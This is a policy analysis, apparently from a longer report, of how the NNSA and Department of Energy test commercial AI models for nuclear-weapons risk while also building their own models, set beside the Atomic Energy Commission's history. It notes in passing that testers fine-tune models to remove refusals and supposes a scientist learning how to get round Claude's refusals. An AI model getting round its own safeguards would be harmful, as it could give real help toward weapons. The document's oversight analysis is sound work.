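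The department's staff want these products too. Dawn Zimmer, DOE's chief information officer, said "Claude … everybody wants it" in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. Her office offers employees Claude and Google's Gemini through a set of tools called Joulix and is adding OpenAI's models. She saw too little demand to add xAI's Grok.

DOE widened its choice of models after the Anthropic dispute showed the danger of relying on one company. This probably makes the testers' position easier, since a department with three interchangeable suppliers can risk annoying one of them. But it also leaves fewer developers in whose success DOE has no stake.

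Hiring an outside test-maker wouldn't fully avoid the problem either. Scale AI, which wrote a chemistry test with the Commerce Department's evaluator, signed a memorandum with DOE in 2026 and then joined the Genesis consortium, according to FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium*.

There is a little evidence that the NNSA has not become lenient with its partners. The only public product of its testing is the classifier that monitors Claude's users for signs of weapons work. A tester that favored the company would be more likely to declare the model safe than to provide a list of warning signs. But this evidence is weak, because the company also got good publicity from the classifier.

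### The same laboratories

No public account names a scientist who both tests commercial models and builds the NNSA's own, so the overlap is documented only at the level of institutions. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* credits the NNSA and "DOE national laboratories" with helping to develop the classifier, but doesn't name the laboratories. The weapons laboratories were very likely among them, since they employ most of the people with the necessary knowledge.

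All three weapons laboratories work on both sides in some way:

- Livermore helped train Chandler and runs the Mjölnir testbed, where utilities can attack their own AI models. DOE's inventory of AI uses also lists it among the laboratories trying out Claude for coding.
- Los Alamos helped train Chandler and hosts OpenAI's models on Venado. Before installing them, it worked with OpenAI on AI safety.
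- Sandia led the work on Chandler, used an OpenAI model to help design Aires Tide, and runs a project that tests AI systems for the power grid.

Neither grid project tests for nuclear risk. They do show that these laboratories treat building and testing as parts of the same job.

At headquarters, different offices handle building and testing. In 2024 the official who spoke for the Claude tests was Wendin Smith, who ran the NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, according to Axios. The Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, which exists to model warheads, funded Chandler. Smith's office had no obvious stake in Chandler's success, but both offices use the same laboratories.

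Any bias in the testing would most likely be unintentional. A physicist may give the benefit of the doubt to a model that a colleague relies on, or pick questions that suit the models she already knows. Information could also leak between companies. A Los Alamos scientist who learned from a confidential test how to get round Claude's refusals, and who then advised OpenAI on safety, might pass on something useful without meaning to. There is no evidence that either the bias or the leak has happened.

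The weapons laboratories also belong to the Genesis consortium, as do the firms whose models they may have to evaluate. The consortium's members include all 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites.

### One chain of command, and the Anthropic dispute

The NNSA's testers report to Williams, who reports to Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy. Gil, who runs Genesis, also reports to Wright, and Wright reports to the president. In 2026 Trump fell out with Anthropic, and what followed is the best available evidence of how reliable the testing remains when a top official is angry with a company.

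The dispute was over the limits Anthropic put on the Pentagon's use of Claude. According to a Washington Post account that Salem cites, it came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

On February 27 Trump wrote on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (Fortune, 2026). Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

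The NNSA complied quickly. It told its teams to "pause work" it was funding wherever they were using Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic "stop-work" orders, according to evidence summarised in an August 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The agency's public statement in early March was much milder and mentioned only a review of contracts and uses.

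Lin's summary doesn't specify what work the orders covered. A stop-work order implies that Anthropic was doing work for the NNSA, and their known projects together were the nuclear evaluations and the classifier. The orders therefore very likely stopped at least part of the testing, though neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed this.

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on March 9, named DOE and Wright among the defendants and cited the company's 2024 work with the department as a reason to doubt that Anthropic was a security risk.

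Lin sided with the company on March 26. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or anything they had done in response to it, which should include the NNSA's stop-work orders. The order took effect after seven days, but it left the agencies free to do anything they could lawfully have done before February 27. The NNSA could presumably still let an agreement lapse for reasons other than the directive.

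In April an appeals court in Washington refused to block the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which the company had challenged there in a separate case (PBS News, *Appeals court decides against Anthropic*, 2026). The decision concerned the military and did not change DOE's position.

Much of the department kept using Claude. Zimmer told FedScoop in the summer that DOE had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024, and that it would wait to see how the case turned out. The Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest labs were trying it for coding, and staff used it to draft documents and search for information. During this time, nobody outside the department could say whether its weapons scientists were still checking Claude for nuclear risk.

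If Trump really believed that Anthropic endangered national security, he had more reason than before to keep weapons scientists examining Claude. Testing a company's model isn't the same as being its customer. Stopping the tests would do Anthropic very little harm, since the public can use Claude whether or not the NNSA is checking it.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked the Pentagon's designation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. MeriTalk reported that she also ruled against eight other agencies, including DOE, for ending their use of Anthropic's products. Agencies that had taken only interim measures won on that point, so she seems to have considered DOE's action more than a pause. The government defeated one claim,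 that Trump had exceeded his powers. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

It is still not publicly known whether the nuclear testing of Claude has resumed. Anthropic's donations to Genesis don't show whether it has, since a company can donate without its models undergoing a top secret test.

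A president's quarrel with a company over military contracts quickly affected the nuclear testers, and nobody at the NNSA or DOE is known to have resisted. The dispute probably caused a gap in testing for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. Such a gap is close to a distorted result, though as far as anyone outside knows, the dispute did not distort any results.

Lin concluded that Pentagon officials had used national security as a pretext to make an example of a critic, and she could check their claims against emails and memos. If an administration wanted to punish a company through a nuclear finding, the supporting evidence would be classified, and a judge would find the pretext much harder to detect. Classification could also hide a decision not to write a finding that would hurt a favoured company.

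No one has shown that anything like this has happened at the NNSA. When the administration made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in June, the company said the reason was unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. No public evidence links the withdrawal to the NNSA's testing.

### A borderline result, step by step

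The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer that has given DOE $200 million in computing time hands its new model to the NNSA a month before release. The testers ask it 50 hard questions, and the weapons designers decide that three of the answers would really help someone who was stuck. The developer's previous model gave one such answer, and nobody restricted that model.

Three helpful answers instead of one could mean that the new model is more dangerous, or it could be luck. If the two models were equally good and gave four helpful answers between them, the new one would account for at least three about 31 per cent of the time. Statistics can't settle the matter, so whoever reports the result has to choose how to describe it. They could soften it without lying, because both "the model gives meaningful help at several steps" and "performance is similar to the previous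 version" would be defensible.

| Who could soften it | How | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| A tester | Decide that one of the three answers is already public | Other testers who saw the answer |
| The team leader | Leave out an answer that appeared only after fine-tuning | The testers, if they read the summary |
| The head of the testing office | Ask for more tests, so that the finding arrives after release | The team, and perhaps the company |
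| The administrator or the Secretary | Tell the White House and the company that the model is "similar" to the last one | The office head and a few aides |
| The company | Announce that the NNSA tested the model, and omit the result | The NNSA, which can't easily correct it |

The people in this table differ in how much they know about the gift. TechWerx, which the Department of Energy describes as a partnership intermediary operated by RTI International, runs the consortium from outside the NNSA. A tester would probably know of the $200 million only from a press release, unless her own project was using some of it. Wright and Gil would know about it in detail but would be unlikely to read the 50 answers. The people with the strongest motive to soften the result are therefore the least likely to have read the answers, and at each higher level that receives the finding, fewer people can compare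 its wording with what the model wrote.

A tester who thought her superiors had weakened the finding could complain inside the department or to officials with the right clearances, but she couldn't show the answers to a journalist without committing a crime.

That is why the clean public record is weak evidence. Say someone starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that the NNSA has softened at least one result, and a 5 per cent chance that such a case would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the 20 per cent only to

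(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.19

or about 19 per cent.

Some incentives also discourage softening the results. Weapons scientists have spent their careers trying to keep bombs away from terrorists, and everyone in the table would share the blame if the model later helped a terrorist. The company may also want the bad news, because adding a filter before release is easier than explaining afterwards why there wasn't one.

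### Why the overlap also helps

People who train models tend to know how models fail. The teams behind Chandler already train large models on the laboratories' own computers, and testing a commercial model by fine-tuning it to remove its refusals takes nearly the same skill. Few arms-control specialists could run that test. The Chandler teams have also had to worry about models memorising and repeating secret documents, so they know how to recognise such a leak.

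The overlap also makes access easier. Companies bring their models to the laboratories because they want customers, and they do the slow work of getting the models onto secure networks. According to Anthropic's complaint, its staff had security clearances, so testers can discuss at least some findings with them. A tester that did no other business with these companies would have to negotiate all of this separately, with less to offer in return.

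The version of a model that a national laboratory uses often differs from the public version. Anthropic makes "Claude Gov" models for national security customers, which are less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents or military operations. The NNSA still needs the public version, with its safeguards, to find out what an ordinary user could get from Claude, but Anthropic has no commercial reason to install that version on a classified computer.

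## The Atomic Energy Commission, which was split over a similar conflict

The Department of Energy's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), also judged the safety of a technology it promoted, nuclear power, for 20 years until Congress broke it up in 1974. The AEC tried to keep some of its safety problems quiet, but many came out, so the conflict is unusually well documented.

### How one agency got both jobs

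In 1946 Congress gave the AEC's five commissioners a near-monopoly on atomic technology, mainly for weapons. By the early 1950s officials worried that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, and Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race". In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies. The AEC now had three jobs: making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards (official historians Walker and Wellock, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, 2010).

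The AEC worked hard to encourage the industry. It offered companies research in its national laboratories, paid for some of their own research, and for seven years waived the charges on the reactor fuel it lent them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, it tried to ensure safety without imposing requirements strict enough to hold back the industry. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

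Despite Libby's worry, the AEC did not ignore safety. Its officials knew that one bad accident could destroy the industry, and Walker and Wellock think its early rules reflected the best science of the time. But judgements about safety were uncertain while a new reactor was visible progress, and it was easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build the reactors.

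### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, privately told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

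In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he was going to the groundbreaking ceremony in August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to issue a permit. The next day Murray revealed the panel's doubts while explaining why the AEC needed research money. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the AEC was legally required to keep informed, asked for the panel's report. The AEC would hand it over only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC turned him down.

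The AEC's regulatory staff were more optimistic than the panel because the company had promised to run tests. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

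The Joint Committee's staff then studied whether to put promotion and regulation in separate agencies. They advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for an agency that only regulated. Congress settled for smaller reforms in 1957, which gave the panel a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all of these reforms but accepted them because they were part of an accident insurance bill it badly wanted.

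### Separate offices and the cooling tests

In 1961 the AEC put its regulators under their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different site. But the regulators still answered to the same commissioners as the developers and depended on the development side for research. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to split the AEC, found that the managers of safety research still worked on the development side. Contractors did the research itself, mostly in AEC-owned facilities.

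Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' caseload grew by about 600 per cent and their staff by about 50 per cent, so the caseload per employee rose nearly fivefold. The new plants were also much bigger. The AEC's experts realised that if the core of a large reactor melted, the building around it might not contain the radiation. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which pumps water into the core if a pipe breaks.

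The AEC had little evidence that these systems worked. It was building a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its regulators and the outside panel.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too different from a real reactor for the tests to prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict the course of an accident.

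The AEC tried to hide the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 it published interim rules on emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

The news got out anyway. The AEC held public hearings that began in early 1972, took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of its own experts disagreed about the value of the rules. The final version made only small, though important, changes to the interim rules, so those were probably not far wrong. But the AEC's haste and secrecy had made it easy to believe that it cared more about building reactors than about safety.

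### What Congress changed in 1974

Some supporters of splitting the AEC wanted stricter regulation, while others wanted quicker permits. One critic said that letting the AEC regulate nuclear power was like letting the fox guard the henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted a new agency that would license plants faster. The AEC itself had also asked for the separation that year.

The opening section of the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) declared it "in the public interest" to separate licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work. President Ford signed the Act on October 11, 1974. According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on January 19, 1975, along with the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's laboratories and weapons work. The development agency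 became part of DOE in 1977.

According to the Senate committee's figures, the AEC's regulatory side received 3.8 per cent of the agency's spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969, and still only 14 per cent in 1974. The regulatory side had one laboratory, worth less than $5 million, while all the AEC's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion.

The table compares the AEC's regulators with the commission in the Senate committee's bill, which Congress later renamed the NRC.

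| | AEC regulators, 1974 | New commission, as the Senate committee proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A director under commissioners who also ran development | Commissioners from both parties, confirmed by the Senate, who only regulate |
| Staff | 1,400 | 1,923, before adding researchers |
| Yearly operating budget | $54.4 million | $125.4 million |
| Safety research | Managed by the development side | Managed by the commission's own research office |
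| Public information | Hearings and the outside panel's reports on licence applications | Also prompt reports of abnormal events at licensed plants, and a yearly assessment of risks |

The regulatory budget more than doubled, but the committee expected the two new agencies together to cost only about $4 million a year more than the Atomic Energy Commission had. Most of the increase was presumably safety research money that the development side had controlled.

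The committee added the research office. The Nixon administration's original bill would have left the new commission to rely on the development agency's staff or on contractors for its research, much as the AEC's regulators had. Even with its own research managers, the commission would need access to the development agency's laboratories, so the separation was never complete.

Walker and Wellock think the split made it harder for the goal of developing nuclear power to override safety decisions. The NRC still made mistakes. In March 1979, four years after it opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together.

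### What Congress left alone

Congress split off only the regulation of commercial nuclear power. The new commission could license a few of the development agency's demonstration reactors and waste stores, but not the agency's other nuclear work, including weapons.

The Senate committee tried to fill the gap by having an assistant administrator for environment and safety inspect all of the agency's nuclear programmes, including weapons facilities, for leaks of radioactive waste and weak protection against theft and sabotage. But he would report to the administrator, who was also in charge of making the weapons. Congress had just decided that roughly the same arrangement was unacceptable for commercial reactors.

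Congress also doubted that weapons belonged in an energy agency. The committee's bill gave the administrator and the Secretary of Defense a year to study whether the Pentagon should take them over. The weapons stayed in the energy agency. The department's chief historian, Eric Boyle, said in an article by the Department of Energy (2025) that more than two-thirds of its budget in recent years had gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including cleaning up old sites.

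In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body that reviews safety at DOE's weapons sites. The board makes recommendations to the Secretary of Energy but can't enforce them.

### Five questions for any tester

The AEC's history suggests five questions to ask about any government body that tests a technology.

1. Who appoints and removes its head? The AEC's regulators had their own director and their own offices, but the commissioners above him wanted reactors built. In the Senate committee's bill, the heads of the new commission's main offices served at the pleasure of commissioners who had no reactors to promote.
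2. Who pays for it? The AEC never had to order anyone to change a finding about emergency cooling. It could simply delay the research that would have produced one.
3. Who holds the findings, and who may publish them? The outside panel's warning about the Detroit reactor belonged to the AEC, which could refuse to give it even to the governor of the state concerned.
4. Does it examine its own department's systems? After 1974 an independent commission checked the utilities' reactors, while the government mostly checked its own.
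5. Can a cleared outsider review its work? When findings are secret, an outsider with a security clearance is the nearest substitute for the public hearings that exposed the dispute over emergency cooling.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. In 1956 competent outsiders clearly warned the AEC, and the commissioners issued the permit anyway.

The third question probably matters most for a body that can't forbid anything. A regulator can refuse a licence even if it explains its reasons poorly, but a tester can only report what it found, so whoever controls the report controls nearly all of the tester's influence.

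### Where the comparison breaks down

The NNSA's conflict of interest is weaker than the AEC's in one important way. Nobody could build a commercial reactor without the AEC's permit, so a lenient decision could allow one near Detroit. The NNSA does not license AI models, so a company could release its model whatever the NNSA found, though a lenient evaluation might give it less reason to add a safeguard first.

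DOE also has less reason than the AEC had to want the industry to grow. The 1954 Act made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal, and members of Congress threatened to have the AEC build plants itself if companies were too slow. DOE mostly wants AI companies' tools. It doesn't sell AI models, and the companies don't need its help to find customers.

The AEC subsidised the companies it regulated, but DOE receives donations from AI companies, which makes it dependent on them in a way the AEC was not. The AEC feared that a whole industry might fail to appear, while DOE has more to fear from losing a particular donor, which could make it lenient with one company and strict with another.

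The NNSA's conflict is also much harder to see than the AEC's was. In 1969 two Livermore scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, said publicly that the AEC's radiation limits could cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose. Most specialists thought they had greatly exaggerated the danger, but anyone could follow the argument and the reply. A Livermore scientist with a similar complaint about the NNSA's AI tests could not make it in public.

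The emergency cooling tests were about water and steam, so engineers outside the government could argue over them for months. Reactor accidents are also hard to hide, whereas if an AI model helped a terrorist, investigators might never learn which model it was or whether the testers had missed something.

The two cases also differ in staffing. The recruitment problem that deterred Congress from splitting the AEC in the 1950s had eased by 1974. By then the AEC had 1,400 regulatory staff who could move to a new agency, and a growing industry employed many nuclear engineers. The NNSA's AI tests depend on weapons designers, whom no commercial industry trains. The closest precedent for the tests is therefore the weapons complex, which Congress left to check itself in 1974 and gave no outside adviser until 1988.

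## What separates the two roles today

The law separates the people who test commercial models for the NNSA from the officials who run Genesis, but not from the NNSA's own AI builders, and DOE has published no rule that separates the testers from those builders. The table applies the five questions from the Atomic Energy Commission's history to DOE today and to the AEC's regulators in 1974, just before Congress moved them to a new agency.

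| Question | The NNSA's AI testing in 2026 | Compared with the AEC's regulators in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its head? | The president appoints the NNSA's administrator, who also oversees its work on building AI | About the same |
| Who pays for it? | Congress, probably through a different account from the one that pays for weapons AI | Better |
| Who holds the findings, and who may publish them? | The NNSA, with no public duty to publish anything | Worse, because the AEC held public hearings on reactors |
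| Does it examine its own department's systems? | Nothing public shows that it does | About the same |
| Can a cleared outsider review its work? | Auditors could, but none seems to have published a review | Worse, because the AEC had a standing panel of outside experts |

### What semi-autonomy protects

Congress created the NNSA after a 1999 alarm over Chinese spying on the weapons laboratories. Many members blamed the Department of Energy's management and wanted a nuclear agency that the rest of the department couldn't interfere with. Under the NNSA Act, the agency's employees answer only to the administrator, to people he designates within the agency, and to the Secretary of Energy acting through him. The Secretary can delegate that power only to the Deputy Secretary. The same limits apply to the staff of the NNSA's contractors, who include nearly everyone at the weapons laboratories.

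Darío Gil therefore has no authority over the nuclear tests. If a physicist at Livermore found that a model from one of Genesis's donors gave real help with a bomb, she could ignore any objection from Gil. To get the finding changed, he would have to persuade Wright, who would have to go through Williams. With narrow exceptions, Congress also barred anyone from holding a post in the NNSA and another elsewhere in the department at the same time, so a Genesis official can't also be an NNSA official. Laboratory scientists can take part in both projects because they work for contractors and the ban covers only federal posts.

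The protection does not apply to the Secretary, Wright, who supervises both Gil and Williams, and the NNSA sent its stop-work orders promptly after the president's social media post about Anthropic. It also does not apply inside the NNSA, where Williams is responsible for both Chandler and the tests. In 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by former Lockheed Martin chief Norman Augustine and retired admiral Richard Mies concluded that the 1999 reform had failed to produce the agency Congress intended.

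The NNSA's semi-autonomy can also keep out people who might usefully check its testers, since DOE's civilian AI office can't give it orders. But Congress let the Secretary direct officials from outside the NNSA to review its programmes and advise him, so Wright could have the nuclear testing of AI models reviewed under existing law. Williams may set policies that apply only to the NNSA unless the Secretary objects, and he could use that power to keep AI builders away from test records. Neither man has announced such a step.

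The testers' budget is probably safer than the AEC regulators' budget was. Congress funds the NNSA's warhead work, including the computing programme that paid for Chandler, through an account called Weapons Activities, and its work against nuclear terrorism through a separate nonproliferation account. If the AI testing belongs to the nonproliferation account, which seems likely given the office that spoke for it in 2024, Williams would need permission from Congress to move testing money to Chandler. The AEC's managers didn't need such permission when they diverted safety money to the breeder reactor. But the NNSA doesn't appear to publish what it spends on testing AI, so outsiders would hardly notice a cut within the account.

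### Conflict-of-interest rules for the laboratories

DOE's laboratories, as FFRDCs, must be free of organisational conflicts of interest. The department's standard contract clause on such conflicts aims to stop a contractor's other business from biasing its work for DOE, and to stop the contractor from using that work to gain an unfair advantage over its competitors.

These rules deal fairly well with ordinary conflicts. If a company that helped run a weapons laboratory also owned a large stake in an AI developer, it would have to disclose the stake, and DOE could keep the laboratory from working on that developer's models. A laboratory scientist who wanted to advise OpenAI for a fee would need her employer's approval. A criminal law also bars the NNSA's civil servants from working on matters that affect their personal finances. It doesn't apply to contractor staff, who do most of the technical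 work, so for them the department relies on contracts and the laboratories' policies.

The rules are much less useful when the interest belongs to DOE itself. A laboratory has to be objective on behalf of its sponsoring agency, and here the agency also wants Genesis-Science-1 to succeed. If a Los Alamos team evaluated OpenAI's models leniently because colleagues depended on the ones on Venado, it would breach its duty of objectivity. But nobody on the team would have shares or a consulting fee to disclose, and any disclosure would go to DOE, which depends on the same models.

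Federal rules have also long forbidden FFRDCs from using their special access to compete with private companies. These rules would presumably stop a laboratory from selling a model trained on a company's test answers. It is less clear whether they would stop the NNSA from using those answers to improve Chandler, which it doesn't sell.

When an outside company pays a laboratory for research, DOE has to approve the work, so a federal official has a chance to notice that a team about to take an AI developer's money is also due to test that developer's model. A donation to Genesis would not come up in this review, because it doesn't go to the team.

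### No published wall

The usual way to let one organisation do two conflicting jobs is to separate the staff with written rules. An accounting firm, for example, may bar the people who audit a bank from advising it on its software. Rules for the NNSA would have to specify who may test commercial models, whether the same people may build the agency's own, and what happens to the answers after testing.

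DOE and the NNSA don't appear to have published a rule separating the two roles, though a classified one may exist. The agreements with companies probably also limit what the NNSA may do with their models, since Anthropic is unlikely to have given a weapons agency access to Claude without some terms on its use. Those agreements aren't public either.

DOE's secrecy rules probably provide part of a barrier by accident. People with a clearance can see Restricted Data only if they need it for their work. The department also divides its most sensitive weapons information into numbered "Sigma" categories, each requiring separate approval. Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices, the crude kind a terrorist might build. A record of Claude's answers about such a device, with an expert's corrections, would very likely fall into that category. If it did, the Chandler team couldn't add it to a shared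 model that people without the approval could use.

This protects classified information better than it protects the integrity of the evaluation. The same physicist could hold a Sigma 20 approval and work on Chandler, and she could take what she had learned about Claude's weaknesses from one job to the other without copying any documents.

### Who tests the department's own models

Federal AI rules leave gaps around the two models where an outside check would matter most. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must write an assessment of each such system, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. This is a sensible minimum for a department that builds its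 own AI.

Chandler seems to be exempt from the requirement because the memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems. For those systems, Biden's White House issued a separate framework alongside its October 2024 memorandum, which required agencies to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions before using them. Trump rescinded the guidance accompanying that memorandum when he issued NSPM-11. The testing methods he then ordered from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence may eventually fill the gap, if they cover the NNSA.

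The NNSA can draw on a good tradition of its own. Because the United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them, the weapons laboratories check one another's judgements about them. Livermore's designers, for example, have spent decades looking for mistakes in Los Alamos's work. For the yearly assessment of the stockpile, the law requires each laboratory to have its conclusions challenged by a "red team" that includes experts from the other laboratories.

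That method works less well for Chandler because all three laboratories trained it, so a Livermore scientist would be reviewing a model her own laboratory helped make. Pacific Northwest has cleared staff and does a lot of work for the NNSA, and its experts could check whether the model leaks documents or makes things up. But they don't design warheads, so they might not notice a subtly wrong answer about one.

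Aires Tide was easier to check because physics simulations and balloon drops tested the design, regardless of how reliable the model that suggested it was. The danger is greater when an engineer acts on a written answer from Chandler without running a simulation. The weapons laboratories presumably have rules about this, but they have published neither the rules nor an error rate.

With Genesis-Science-1, the department has to worry more about answers that could be misused than about wrong ones. The budget office's memorandum covers how agencies use AI and doesn't obviously extend to a model that a company releases publicly with an agency's help, so nobody independent of Arcee and DOE seems to have a duty to test this model before its release.

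Biden's October 2024 memorandum covered such models, but it is no longer in force. The NNSA could still test Genesis-Science-1 at Wright's request. Once the weights were public, anyone could test them, including CAISI, which published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models in 2025. But a bad result would then come too late to prevent the release.

### What the auditors can see

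Auditors with the right clearances could find out whether the NNSA had softened a result. DOE's Inspector General may audit any part of the department, including the NNSA and its contractors, and by law the Secretary can't stop an audit. In the invented case of the three helpful answers, an auditor could compare the testers' notes with the summary that reached the administrator to see whether the wording had changed. To judge whether the answers were dangerous, she would need help from a weapons designer, who would probably come from the laboratories she was auditing.

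The Inspector General is also easier to remove than the law suggests. In January 2025, Trump dismissed DOE's Inspector General and more than a dozen at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

The Office of Enterprise Assessments has a narrower job, inspecting safety and security across the department. It reports to the Secretary and is independent of the managers who run each site. Its staff try to break into DOE's computer networks to find weaknesses. They would be well suited to checking whether Anthropic's weights were secure on an NNSA machine, or whether a Chandler developer could open the test records, but they don't usually judge the quality of AI evaluations.

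The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has the advantage of not answering to the president. It regularly examines the NNSA's warhead programmes and writes classified reports when necessary. But neither the GAO nor the Inspector General appears to have published an audit of the nuclear testing of AI models, or of how the NNSA keeps that testing apart from its own AI projects.

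### Executive Order 14409

Outside the department, the main rules on testing frontier models come from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The delay seems to have changed little, since the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

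The White House put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in charge of the testing scheme, with 60 days to set it up. It works in four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks, and decide how high a model has to score to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.
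3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

The Energy Department has no named role in this, even though attacks on power companies are among the obvious dangers. It could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate", whereas the Commerce Department must be consulted.

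The order selects models for early attention based on their skill at hacking. If a model trained heavily on physics and engineering were brilliant at weapons design but mediocre at hacking, the NSA's director would have no reason to designate it, and the order would give its developer no reason to show it to anyone early. The best general models tend to be good at many things, so the order would probably cover most of the models that worry the NNSA. It would be most likely to miss a specialised scientific model, which is the kind DOE is building.

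Even for a covered model, the public can't tell whether the NNSA gets any of the 30 days. The White House finished the scheme on time in August and briefed companies on it, but hadn't published it by mid-September. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials expected the scheme to mirror evaluations already under way, which could include the NNSA's. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, although Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

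The order requires the agencies to protect the models they receive with rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk and "use", which is better than anything public about nuclear testing. A rule on use could stop the government from training its own systems on a company's model. The rules are as secret as the rest of the scheme, but developers know they have a right to ask for them.

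Because the order rules out licensing, the NSA director's decision has no direct effect on whether a company can release its model.

### How CAISI and the NNSA divide the work

The division of roles between CAISI and the other testers described below comes from several documents with different dates. No single public order sets it out.

| Danger | Main government tester | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
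| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA | DOE's own description of its role, since Trump replaced Biden's memorandum |
| Cyberattacks, in classified tests | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Executive Order 14409 |
| Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, in unclassified tests | CAISI | The Commerce Secretary's statement of June 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons, in classified tests | Unclear | Biden told DOE to set up a pilot project, but that instruction has lapsed |

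When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its present job in June 2025, he named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to concentrate on, left out nuclear ones, and told it to work with other agencies, including DOE. A month later, Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI lead the government's evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that have expertise in nuclear and other weapons. CAISI can't check an answer about warhead design, so in practice the NNSA has to do that part, although the plan could be read as putting CAISI above it.

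CAISI and DOE gained a formal link in November 2024, when CAISI, under its old name, set up a task force on testing AI for national security risks, with members from DOE and ten of its laboratories. Neither body seems to have said recently whether the task force still meets. Without such a link, a developer deals with each body separately, and DOE staff who test a model's answers about plutonium might not learn of a weakness that CAISI found in the same model's refusals.

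CAISI doesn't have DOE's particular conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department isn't building a rival model or running its laboratories on donated tokens, though Commerce does exist partly to promote American business. CAISI is also small and unsettled, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Livermore alone spent $10 million on research every two days in 2024. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director.

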